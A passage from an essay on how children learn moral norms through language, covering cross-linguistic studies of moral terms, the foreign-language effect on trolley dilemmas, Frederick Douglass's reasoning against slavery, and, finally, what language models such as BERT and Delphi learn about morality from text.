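The 95% figure is probably much too high. "Help" was one of the most common words in the care category, and Ramezani and colleagues give "help me" as an example of how people talk about caring. But a one-year-old can say "help me" to get help without having any view about whether people ought to help each other.

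The dictionary also misses moral talk that contains no moral words. When the researchers looked for such talk, care still dominated the children's moral talk, but fairness and authority made up more of the adults' than the dictionary had shown. One adult, for example, told a child that one was enough, and another said "Yes, you are going". The recordings also come from North American families speaking one language. Parents in Bhubaneswar care a good deal about what widows eat, and might talk far more about purity.

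### What a computer could learn from the recordings

Ramezani and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn anything about morality from these conversations. They trained simple classifiers, which are programs that sort sentences into categories, on the moral utterances and tested them on tweets, Reddit comments and a collection of everyday rules of conduct, all written by adults. The best classifier trained on the children's speech correctly judged whether a tweet was about morality 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to choose among ten moral categories, such as care or cheating, it was right 30% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

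However, this classifier also relied on adult writing. It represented each word as a list of numbers that other researchers had calculated from a large amount of text, giving similar numbers to words that adults use in similar contexts. This allowed it to connect "hurt" in a nursery with "assault" in a tweet. When Ramezani and colleagues calculated the numbers from the family recordings alone, the scores on tweets fell to about 53% and 13%. On the Reddit comments, the resulting classifiers did no better than ones trained on random utterances without any moral words.

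Classifiers that learned only from recordings of conversation between children and caretakers were barely better than guessing at recognising that a sentence was about harm, which is easier than judging whether the harm was wrong. This result does not support Ramezani and colleagues' conclusion that such conversation is enough to support moral judgments about new situations. But the poor scores don't show that the talk contains too little for a child to learn from. The classifiers averaged the numbers for all the words in a sentence, so they could not tell "he hit her" from "she hit him". A child can usually tell the two apart, and can also see who is crying.

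### "I feel like" and "we always"

The recordings show what families say to children, but not what effect it has. Experimenters can test this by changing a few words and keeping everything else the same. In Li's tea-party experiment, children of three and a half helped set the table with a woman or a six-year-old girl. Their partner recommended some items as the ones people always used there, and others as the ones she felt like using that day. The children followed her recommendations more often when she presented them as norms, whether she was the woman or the girl. Durkheim would have expected the wording to have this effect only when an adult used it.

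A pronoun can have a similar effect. If someone explaining a game says "you put the red one on top", she seems to be giving the rule, whereas "I put the red one on top" only describes what she does. *Learning the rules of the game* (Orvell, Elli and colleagues, 2022) tested 146 American children aged four to nine. They tended to think an action was correct if the speaker described it with "you" or "we" instead of "I", and the youngest did not differ reliably from the oldest. An earlier study, *That's how "you" do it*, found that children use "you" in this general sense to express norms from early childhood. In *From 'Me' to 'We'* (Orvell, Simmons and colleagues, 2025), children also inferred that a child who talked in this general way, especially with "we", belonged to a cooperative and inclusive class.

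Adults can also state a norm as if it were a fact. *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers* gives the English example "Boys don't cry". A boy who hears this will know what people expect of him, but a search for moral vocabulary could easily miss it because it contains no "should" or obviously moral word.

Most of these experiments were about conventions, such as which plate to use. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study of children in the Congo Basin that also reviews earlier research, describes one that comes closer to morality. In that experiment, German children aged six to nine were more likely to share if an experimenter said they could share as they thought they *ought* to than if he said they could share as they wished. He did not tell them what they ought to do, so they must have known already, and the word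 only reminded them.

In another of Li's experiments, children aged four to five and a half discussed with a puppet how to divide things between two characters. Sometimes the puppet disagreed with the child, and sometimes it asked for a reason. Both made the children more likely to decide fairly. Asking for a reason does not tell children which division is fair, so here talk seems to have helped by making them think, as constructivists would expect.

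Because the experimenters decided which children heard which words, these results are good evidence that wording affects what children do. But the experimenters measured the effects within minutes, and nobody knows how much thousands of such remarks over several years contribute to the norms a child ends up with, or whether the child would have acquired the same norms without them.

### Rules that nobody states

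Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello studied whether children infer norms when adults use no normative words. The Congo Basin study summarises a finding of this kind, that three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object in a particular way just once will protest if somebody then uses it differently. According to the size principle, a single example is weak evidence for a narrow rule, so the children must already expect adults to be following rules.

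Children may be too quick to assume that a norm governs an action. Many actions have no such norm, and *The emergence of human prosociality* gives petting a dog as an example. A child who assumes that every action follows a rule will learn many rules that don't exist, and other people may have to tell her that she can do as she likes.

These experiments show that a child can learn a particular norm without hearing anyone state it, but not that she could have the idea of a norm without language, because three-year-olds have already heard many remarks like "that's not how you do it". Children may have part of the idea before they can talk. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen with surprise. The babies seemed surprised when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone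 who behaved differently. But a baby can expect a group to reject someone without thinking that the person did anything wrong.

Using an object in an unusual way also harms nobody, so these results may not apply to moral norms. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, found that children in an unfamiliar setting quickly inferred the local norms about benefiting other people and changed their behaviour to match. This could mean children learn generosity from example, though they may only have wanted to fit in.

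What people do sometimes differs from what they approve of. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, what a group did influenced young children more than how the group reacted to it. If the same is true at home, a father who shouts at his son for shouting may be teaching him to shout.

Correction can also teach a rule without any explanation, at least to adults. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, asked people which of two groups of hostages to save, and told them only whether each choice was "correct". The participants learned an arbitrary rule about the number of spots on a picture of a die, and kept following it after the feedback stopped. But they preferred to save more people when the rule would have saved fewer, so they had learned what the experimenter wanted without coming to value it.

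### Scolding in Kenya, New York and Taipei

At home, instruction, example and punishment usually come together. Sripada and Stich describe how the psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards analysed records of children breaking rules among Luo speakers in southern Kenya and in a class of toddlers in Poughkeepsie, New York. In both places, adults often told children explicitly and repeatedly what to do, and also used commands and threats. This supports the immersion view, since the two places have little else in common. But threats are hard to classify as either talk or punishment. "Stop that or I'll smack you" is a sentence, but a child may obey it only because she remembers being smacked before.

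Shaming is just as hard to classify. Heidi Fung, who studied families with small children in Taipei, described how adults, often half in play, shamed a child who had misbehaved. A transcript would record only the words that tell the child what she did wrong, but she also feels the disapproval of people she loves and sees what they think a person should be ashamed of.

Researchers who compare families therefore have trouble working out whether talk, example or punishment has the effect. Parents who explain a lot may also hit less and behave better themselves. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a calm child gives her parents more chance to explain. Following the same families for several years would help to show which came first. Coaching some parents, chosen at random, to give reasons for what they forbid, and later comparing their children with others, would be better still.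 Even that would not completely separate talk from example, because a father who kneels down and explains to his son why biting hurts is also showing him how to treat somebody who has done wrong.

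## Whether speakers of different languages judge differently

If talk helps to shape a child's values, it might matter which language a father uses to explain to his son why biting hurts. *Linguistic relativity* is the idea that people's language affects how they think, and many associate it with the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. If it applies to moral judgment, two people who grew up alike in everything but language would still judge some acts differently.

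Groups that differ only in language are hard to find. The families in Bhubaneswar and Chicago who disagreed about a widow eating fish spoke different languages, but they also had different religions, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the effect of language. Some researchers have therefore compared what moral words mean to the people who use them, and others have questioned bilinguals in one of their languages or the other.

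### Spitting and killing

In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked about 600 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The Chinese version used *bu daode*, which all but one of 47 bilingual students had given or chosen as the translation of "immoral". Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia, but the Chinese students hardly ever mentioned it. They often mentioned spitting in the street, which few Western students did.

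People may simply list the offences they see most often, so in a second study new students rated 26 acts as immoral, wrong but not exactly "immoral", or not wrong at all. In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Western students. Only 42% in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of the Westerners. The other Beijing students all called killing wrong but not exactly "immoral". Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students see murder as a matter for the law, whereas *daode* concerns the cultivated character prized in Confucian teaching, which people show through small daily courtesies.

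In a third study, Americans and Chinese rated how harmful and how uncivilised the same acts were. They largely agreed about harm (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Among Americans, the share who called an act immoral closely followed its harmfulness (0.92). Among the Chinese, it followed incivility (0.83) and had little to do with harm (0.27). So the Chinese participants did take murder seriously, but the word they were using, which dictionaries translate as "immoral", covers a different range of bad conduct from the English word.

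The Hong Kong students answered the same question in Chinese, with the same word, but their answers fell about halfway between those from Beijing and those from the West. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed heritage, especially in moral education. If they are right, even how people use a moral word depends on more than the language they speak.

### Words without a translation

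Mongolian had no term for morality until the early Soviet period, when Mongolians coined one to translate the European idea, which reached them through Russian. They combined *yos*, roughly the proper way of doing things, with *surtakhuun*, "those things that have been taught". Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people, mostly students, to list either acts that were *yos surtakhuun* or acts that were not. Of the 49 who listed immoral acts, 16 mentioned disrespect and two mentioned killing. In an earlier study, 82% of 60 Americans given the same task in English mentioned killing. The Mongolians listed only about three acts each, at the end of a longer questionnaire, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the contrast is too large to be an accident.

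The linguist Anna Wierzbicka went further, arguing that many languages have no exact equivalents even of "right" and "wrong". Berniūnas notes, however, that words for "good", "bad" and "ought" appear in very different languages. Wierzbicka made a similar case about "fair", which German borrowed from English. On her view, English-speaking researchers who ask people everywhere whether an act is wrong or unfair risk mistaking a local idea for a universal one.

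The usual reply is that people can have a concept without a single word for it. Kovesi's bus conductors complained about wrongly printed tickets for years before they called them "mistickets". Long before Germans borrowed the English word "fair", a German child with the smaller slice of cake could say that this was unjust, or that her brother was mean. People also draw distinctions they cannot put into words, as many did when they judged Ned's use of the railway switch differently from Oscar's.

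The philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Berniūnas quotes, argues that if the human mind naturally separated moral norms from all others, we would expect every language to have words for the distinction, as languages do for good and bad. This is a reasonable doubt about whether "moral" names a universal category. But it doesn't show that people who lack the word judge particular acts differently, and evidence from Mongolia suggests that they often don't. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa gave Mongolian participants a version of Turiel's moral/conventional task. The participants treated offences of all five kinds in moral foundations theory as moral, including harm and unfairness, which Mongolians seldom mention when asked for examples of *yos surtakhuungui*.

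The immersion view also does not need a word for "immoral". The girl in Hanfling's example learns that stealing is wrong from the word "steal", and could do so in a language with no general term for morality. A general term may, however, affect which faults people group together. A child in Beijing who hears *bu daode* said of people who litter may come to think of littering as a character flaw, while a child in Vancouver may think of it as a nuisance.

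### The footbridge in a second language

Comparing countries can never fully separate a language from everything else its speakers share. Researchers can get closer by taking people who know two languages and choosing at random which one to question them in. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) did this in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asking 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel whether they would push the man in the footbridge case. The participants had learned their second language late and did not speak it at home. Of those who read the story in their native language, 20% said they would push him, compared with 33% of those who read it in the foreign one. Psychologists call this difference the *foreign-language effect*.

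Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to push the man when they read the story in a foreign language, whether that language was Spanish or English. The study tested whether each language brings its own culture's values to mind. Spanish-speaking societies tend to put the group before the individual more than English-speaking ones do, so reading in Spanish might make people more willing to sacrifice one man for five. The 725 students in the study were native speakers of either Spanish or English and had learned the other language. Among native English speakers, 18% would push the man when they read the story in English and 40% when they read it in Spanish. Among native Spanish speakers, the figures were 19% in Spanish and 47% in English. Because the effect appeared in both directions, the values of Spanish or English speakers can't explain it.

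The same students also judged a case like Denise's, and about 80% said they would throw the switch, whichever language they read it in. The students reading in a foreign language were therefore not answering at random out of confusion, since that would have brought their figure down towards 50%.

Later research found a smaller and less consistent effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 9,672 people. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by statistical convention. It was 0.32 for cases like the footbridge, where the person deciding has to do the harm directly. By the usual conversion, that would raise the share of people willing to push the man from 20% to about 31%, close to the result of Costa's first experiment but far below that of the second. For cases like the switch, and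 for judgments of everyday conduct, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The result for everyday conduct matters for the wider question because people judge everyday conduct far more often than they make life-or-death decisions.

The effect also depends on how well people know the second language. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments. In those with footbridge-like cases, the effect appeared in nearly 85% of experiments when participants had an intermediate command of the language, but in only about half when they knew it well.

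Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, found that using a foreign language had no effect on people's choices. They registered their predictions in advance and tested 150 Americans on 24 dilemmas and another 121 on a different set, in English or Spanish. They point to a growing number of other studies that found no effect, and suspect that journals have favoured positive results. But their participants had mostly started learning Spanish as children and rated themselves highly fluent, so, judging by the 57 experiments, an effect was less likely.

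### Feeling less, thinking longer or forgetting the rules

Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language weakens emotion. People sweat less when they hear emotional phrases in a language they learned at school, and someone who feels less horror at pushing a man may pay more attention to the five people this would save. This would explain why the switch case, which is less upsetting, showed no effect. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, measured people's emotions as well as their judgments, and their results are a serious problem for Costa's explanation. The foreign language weakened emotion in both cases but changed judgments only about the footbridge, and the weaker emotion did not account for that change.

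Another suggestion is that the effort of reading a foreign language makes people think more carefully. Costa's evidence is mixed. Some of the students also took a three-question logic test, and 60% of those working in the foreign language got at least one answer right, compared with 47% of the others. But students who got every question wrong showed just as large a foreign-language effect. In Hu's first study, people reading Spanish spent about 17 seconds reconsidering their answers, compared with 9 for the others, felt less sure of them and changed their minds more often. They still ended up no more willing to sacrifice anyone, so thinking for longer doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

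Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) point out in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* that people could also choose to push the man either because they care more about saving lives or because they object less to doing harm. Researchers can separate the two by adding cases in which the sacrifice would achieve very little, such as killing one person to spare others minor injuries. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies of this kind in which a foreign language weakened the objection to harm, though their own second study did not find this. If the earlier studies are right, it is misleading to say that a foreign language makes people more rational.

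Geipel and colleagues proposed instead that people have less access to moral and social norms in a foreign language. Using further stories, they found that language affected judgments when the act broke such a norm. Hu and colleagues describe related work in which people judged acts such as incest between consenting adults less harshly in a foreign language. A child hears "you mustn't" thousands of times in her first language, so that language may bring the rules to mind more easily. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* similarly argues that the change is in which reasons are "readily available in the language of deliberation".

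### Venetian at home, Italian at school

If the rules come most easily in the language people first heard them in, the effect should disappear when people learned both languages in childhood. Miozzo, Navarrete and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Language Effect in Decision-making*, tested this in northern Italy, where many people grow up with both Italian and a regional language that other Italians can hardly understand. In and around Venice, they speak Venetian with family, friends and neighbours, and Italian at school, in church and in public offices. Miozzo and colleagues first played proficient speakers endearments, insults and reprimands such as "Be good!", which moved them equally in both languages. Even so, people were more willing to push the man when they heard the footbridge case in Venetian than in Italian. Speakers of Bergamasque, the regional language of Bergamo, showed the same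 pattern.

This result counts against weaker emotion as a full explanation. It also counts against the idea that moral norms are tied to the language people learn as small children, since many of these people were told in Venetian to be good. Miozzo and colleagues think the effect depends on where people use a language. Italians discuss public questions of right and wrong mostly in Italian, so they suggest that Italian reminds people of those discussions, while Venetian and school English do not. A simpler explanation may be that a philosopher's puzzle sounds odd or less serious in Venetian, which is almost never written or used for formal matters.

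A later study, *Moral judgments in native, regional, and foreign languages* (Peressotti, Lorenzoni and Miozzo, 2023), makes the pattern harder to interpret. Italians answered a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, and those who answered in English or Venetian scored higher on harm, fairness and purity than those who answered in Italian. One harm statement was "It can never be right to kill a human being". If moral norms were simply harder to access in English or Venetian, people should have agreed less with statements like this. Perhaps people agree more readily with general principles in a language they seldom use for debating exceptions, but nobody has tested that.

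On either account, the effect comes from how people learned and use a language. Spanish speakers reading English and English speakers reading Spanish moved in the same direction, so the effect does not show that Venetian or English has its own morality. Some other findings do seem to tie values to a particular language. Peressotti and colleagues describe a study in which Chinese–English bilinguals endorsed traditional Chinese values more strongly when they answered in Chinese. Memory could explain this result, because people remember events better in the language in which they happened. Answering in Chinese may have reminded these bilinguals of their parents and what their parents expected.

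### What a clean test would need

A clean test would need people who had learned two languages from birth, from the same parents, and who used both for the same purposes. They would judge the same cases in each language, some starting with one and some with the other. Researchers would also have to say beforehand which acts they expected people to judge more harshly in one language, and why. Otherwise they could interpret a difference in either direction as a sign of that language's morality.

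Trolley problems are a poor test of whether speakers of different languages judge differently, because nothing in the vocabulary of Spanish or English predicts how their speakers should differ about them. Questions about spitting and disrespect would be better. Many students in Hong Kong could answer such questions in either Chinese or English, but Buchtel and colleagues questioned their Hong Kong students only in Chinese. A study should also ask how much students blame someone who spits, and not just whether he is "immoral", or the answers would again show only what the word means.

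The Italian bilinguals come close to meeting the first condition but not the second, since they use their two languages in different places. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues describe Hindi speakers with native-level English, who may come closer to meeting both. They gave much the same judgments in both languages on the footbridge case and on two milder cases about contestants losing their prize money on a television show. One group's results can't rule out a small difference, and Hindi and English have different uses in India too. But if people learned a different view of when to sacrifice one person for others with each language, people this fluent in both should have been among the most likely to judge differently in each.

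## Whether people can reason their way beyond the values they were taught

The girl in the devout village would learn to condemn heretics in whatever language her elders spoke. The immersion view has more trouble explaining how she could ever stop. If she got her ideas of right and wrong from the people who taught her to talk, she seems to have nothing to judge those people by. Yet people sometimes conclude that their own society is badly wrong. Frederick Douglass, born into slavery in Maryland in about 1818 and later a leading abolitionist, wrote a detailed account of how he reached that conclusion.

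### What Douglass inherited and what he added

As a boy, Frederick Douglass watched through the cracks in a closet wall while his master whipped his aunt Esther. He began asking other children why some people were slaves. They told him that God had made white people to be masters and black people to be slaves, and that God was good and knew what was best for everybody. Douglass could not reconcile God's goodness with this account of slavery, because it was "not good to let old master cut the flesh off Esther". He also knew of black people who were free and of slaves who were nearly white, so colour could not be the explanation. Some of the slaves around him said that their parents had been stolen from Africa. By his own account, he was seven or eight when he decided that people had made slavery and could therefore unmake it.

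Much of this reasoning relied on what other people had taught him. He got the idea of a good God from a story that justified slavery, and he learned what stealing was from a society that let some people own others. The new step was to test the story against what he had seen happen to Esther, much as Turiel's child judges the push at the swings by the pain it causes. (Douglass was writing some thirty years later, after long practice as a campaigner, so he may have made the boy's reasoning tidier than it was.)

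At about thirteen, Frederick Douglass, then enslaved in Maryland, bought a schoolbook containing a dialogue in which a recaptured slave out-argues his master, who then frees him. Douglass recalled that the book helped him express thoughts that had "died away for want of utterance". He came to think of slaveholders as "a band of successful robbers", using "robber" in its ordinary sense but rejecting what white Marylanders believed about who owned what. When a later master kept him hungry, he used their belief against them. He reasoned that he and his master's meat were both his master's property, so eating the meat only moved that property from one tub to another.

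In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, an 1852 speech, Douglass told a mostly white audience in Rochester, New York, that they already accepted the premises of the argument against slavery. Virginia had 72 crimes for which a black man could be put to death, and only two of them carried the same penalty for a white man. Douglass argued that Virginians had acknowledged slaves as responsible human beings by passing such laws, since nobody passes them for cattle. His listeners had also declared that people are entitled to liberty, and every man on earth, he said, knows "that slavery is wrong for him". To conclude that slavery is wrong for anyone, they only had to apply the same judgment to everyone in the same position, as Hare thought the word "ought" requires.

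### Repairing a boat at sea

A defender of the immersion view can say that Douglass did what every moral critic does. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a boat that sailors have to repair at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. McDowell uses the same image for ethics. A person whose moral outlook has become second nature can question any part of it, as long as she relies on other parts. Douglass questioned slavery while relying on his beliefs that robbery is wrong and that God is good.

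People who share a language also disagree, and they have words for criticising one another, such as "sham" and "hypocrisy", which Douglass used in Rochester. As a boy, he learned that some people agreed with him about slavery because he often heard white people curse "abolitionists". He didn't know what abolitionists were, and a dictionary defined "abolition" only as "act of abolishing". He understood why the word made slaveholders so angry when he read in a Baltimore newspaper about petitions to Congress against slavery.

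The view that people revise some of their values by relying on others explains how someone can criticise her own society, but rationalists will object that it doesn't explain why some revisions are better than others. Americans who believed in both slavery and equality could make their beliefs consistent by giving up either one. Frederick Douglass wanted them to give up slavery. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, argued in 1848 that the idea that all men are born free and equal was false. Calhoun was also rejecting one value while relying on others, and his beliefs were no less consistent than Douglass's.

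Few people who admire Douglass would accept that abolition would have been the wrong repair in a country that had never declared anyone equal. That would follow if his repair was better because it kept more of what Americans already believed.

Schuringa (2022) suggests a better answer in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*. He points out that McDowell uses "second nature" for both practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a situation calls for, and the particular moral outlook that someone has grown into. Schuringa thinks that practical wisdom, unlike an outlook, has no rivals and stays the same when outlooks change. He illustrates this with the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow people of the American plains, whose idea of courage depended on a life of hunting and warfare that ended when they were confined to a reservation. A wise person could still work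 out what courage required after the old ways of showing it had gone.

On this account, Douglass's repair was better because a wise person would have made it. That is probably true, but it helps only people who can already recognise a wise person, and Calhoun's admirers thought they were following one. The account is also partly rationalist, since it relies on an ability that is the same in every culture. But Schuringa is not a full rationalist, because he follows Aristotle in thinking that people acquire this ability through a good upbringing and cannot have it without the other virtues.

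The rationalist's explanation is that Calhoun's position fails when he imagines changing places with a slave. This is a strong argument against anyone except Hare's fanatic, who would agree to be a slave himself. When Douglass said that every man knows slavery is wrong for him, he was in effect assuming that no slaveholder was such a fanatic, and he was surely right about nearly all of them. But many slaveholders could understand the argument and still keep their slaves.

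### Keeping a judgment after losing the reasons

Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgments by a flash of feeling and look for reasons afterwards. He and two colleagues interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia about a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. The pair use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was OK. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons, pointing out, for example, that there was no risk of pregnancy. By the end, 32% said it was OK. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt reported that many of the rest finally said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong", which psychologists call *moral dumbfounding*.

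In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that such students do have reasons, because they don't believe the story. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the sex would not damage the siblings' relationship, and the average was 25 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 others in much the same way as Haidt. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe that nobody would suffer. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume the act was harmless.

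In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still condemned the siblings. When an interviewer asked them about this, one withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what most people think. The fourth admitted the contradiction but didn't resolve it. Four people are too few to prove much, but the first two did respond to reasoning, and they resolved the contradiction in opposite ways, as Douglass and Calhoun did.

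Other researchers have found more dumbfounding than this, though less than Haidt did. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, used four stories. Participants admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases in interviews, and in 16% and 20% in two later computer tasks. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, report that Royzman's method had a 50% rate of wrongly excluding people from the dumbfounded count, compared with less than 10% for their own method.

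McHugh and colleagues think dumbfounding happens because people rarely discuss taboos. A child learns that incest is wrong from other people's disgust and embarrassment, and since nobody gives her reasons, she has none to offer when an interviewer asks. If so, children learn some norms from other people's reactions, without the reasons that Hanfling thought came with learning to talk. Those norms may be the hardest to reason about later. Still, an interview about an invented case lasts only a few minutes, while Douglass thought about slavery for years and had every motive to continue.

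### A class on eating meat

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether a moral argument can change what people do. Schwitzgebel's earlier finding that ethics professors behave no better than other professors gave some reason to doubt it. In a study published in 2020, the three assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in small groups for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of those who studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

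The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of meal-sized purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. Receipts are better evidence than a questionnaire, because students who only wanted to please their teachers had no need to change what they bought.

The effect might have come from the video upsetting students rather than the article persuading them. In a follow-up, the same researchers had all the students read and discuss an article by the philosopher James Rachels, but showed only half of them footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and purchases of meat fell again, with no detectable difference between students who had seen the footage and those who had not. At another American college, Andrew Jalil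 and colleagues found that students bought less meat after a talk about its effects on health and the climate.

Rachels starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which nearly all the students would have learned at home. He then argues that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for what happens on factory farms. A defender of the immersion view can therefore say that the students were revising one value they had been taught by relying on another. But the argument led some of them to a conclusion that most of the people who raised them did not accept, which is what rationalists say reasoning can do. Even so, after the first class, more than half of the students still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and most of the meat-eating continued.

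### Customs that people follow and resent

Many people who object to the customs they grew up with have never studied moral philosophy. Wainryb and Recchia review research on such people in *Moral Lives Across Cultures*. In 1994, Wainryb and Turiel reported on a Druze community in northern Israel, where husbands and fathers have authority over women. Many women and girls judged the restrictions on them unfair but obeyed, partly out of fear. They said a disobedient wife might be thrown out of her house, divorced against her will or kept from seeing her children. Research in India describes men and women whose ambitions conflicted with their families' expectations. Most of them put off these ambitions until later in life, when their families could no longer threaten to disinherit them.

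Someone who saw only these people's behaviour would conclude that they had absorbed their culture's values. Some cultural psychologists, including Shweder, accept that women in such societies complain, but deny that they mean to challenge the customs. Wainryb and Recchia reply that this interpretation trivialises real anger. Either side could be right about a particular woman, since someone who complains about her husband may or may not object to the authority that custom gives him. But the Druze women called the restrictions themselves unfair, so Shweder's interpretation doesn't fit them well.

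These findings count against any version of the immersion view that says everyone who speaks a language picks up the same norms. Druze women and men speak the same Arabic, so if the women are more willing to call a custom unfair, it is probably because they are the ones who suffer from it. Defenders of the immersion view can answer that women also talk among themselves, and that girls hear things from their mothers and aunts that their brothers don't. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to find girls who object to a custom they have never heard anyone criticise.

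Experience does not always lead people to better views. Wainryb and Recchia describe young people in Colombia who were displaced by war. Like young Americans, they said that stealing and hurting people are wrong everywhere, but an unusual number thought it acceptable to take revenge on members of the group that had displaced their families. They had drawn this conclusion from their own experience and had reasons for it.

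### Reasoning alone and with others

The students in the meat experiments read an argument and then discussed it, so nobody can tell how much each part contributed. Researchers could easily find out by having some students only read the argument. This matters because argument between people takes place in language, and if people mostly change their minds that way, much moral reasoning is itself a kind of immersion. Haidt similarly thought that people seldom argue themselves out of a moral judgment, but that others can talk them into seeing a case differently.

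Douglass formed his views on slavery both by reasoning and by talking with other people. He concluded that colour could not explain slavery because some black people were free, an argument that would be equally good in any language. But he was responding to something other children had told him. In Baltimore he looked for people to argue with. White adults in Maryland were cautious about discussing slavery, but he asked white boys in the street whether he had as good a right to be free as they had. The question troubled them, and he could not remember one who defended slavery. Some of those boys presumably grew up to defend it, or at least to tolerate it.

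Defenders of the immersion view have to concede that a child can compare what her elders say with what she sees, and find fault with it, before anyone has taught her the criticism. They also need a standard for preferring Douglass's repair to Calhoun's, which the two men's shared tradition does not supply. Rationalists have to concede that Douglass's arguments started from premises he had learned from others, including slaveholders, and that he needed a fifty-cent schoolbook to put some of his thoughts into words. They must also accept that a sound argument may change very little by itself. Douglass told his audience in Rochester that they needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument", because they already knew that slavery was wrong.

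## What language models learn about morality from text

A language model, a computer program that learns from written text, cannot test that text against experience, as Frederick Douglass could when he compared what other children told him about slavery with what he had seen happen to his aunt. If such a program can still predict which acts people will call wrong, the information must have been in the text. Researchers can therefore use language models to find out how much about morality can be learned from words alone.

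The first stage of building a language model is *pretraining*. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly web pages, and split it into words and pieces of words, called tokens. Given a passage, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the program to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody tells the program which acts are wrong, but the text contains a vast number of passages like "He had robbed his own grandmother, and when she found out he felt", and the program predicts these better if it gives "ashamed" a higher probability than "hungry". The result is a *base model*. Developers then put most models through *post-training*, which uses examples, feedback or written principles to shape how they respond to users. Base models are the better test of what models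 can learn from text because they haven't yet had this further training.

### A direction from wrong to right

A language model represents a sentence as hundreds of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, an early Google model that learned by filling in missing words. They calculated the direction in which the points for questions such as "Should I lie?" and "Should I help?" differed most. This direction ran roughly from wrong acts to right ones, so they could use it to score any phrase from −1 to 1. "Killing people" scored −1 and "killing time" 0.4. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 people online.

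Some scores were far from people's own judgments. "Eating meat" got −0.6, nearly as low as "eating humans" at −0.7, whereas the people online gave eating meat 0.8. The direction also depended on the starting verbs, which the researchers had chosen because earlier work ranked them as very good, very bad or in between. With random starting verbs, the match with human answers was moderate at best. BERT had absorbed information about right and wrong from its training text, but the researchers needed existing human moral judgments to pick it out.

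### Delphi and its textbook

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put a system called Delphi on a public website, where visitors could describe an act and get a verdict on it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that they built it by further training a pretrained model on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. On new examples, Delphi's verdicts matched the human ones 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Delphi judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

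Delphi was trained on examples of moral judgments, so its success is weaker evidence about what ordinary text contains. But it was already right 86.9% of the time after training on a thousandth of those examples, so much of its ability probably came from its earlier training on general text and on questions about everyday common sense.

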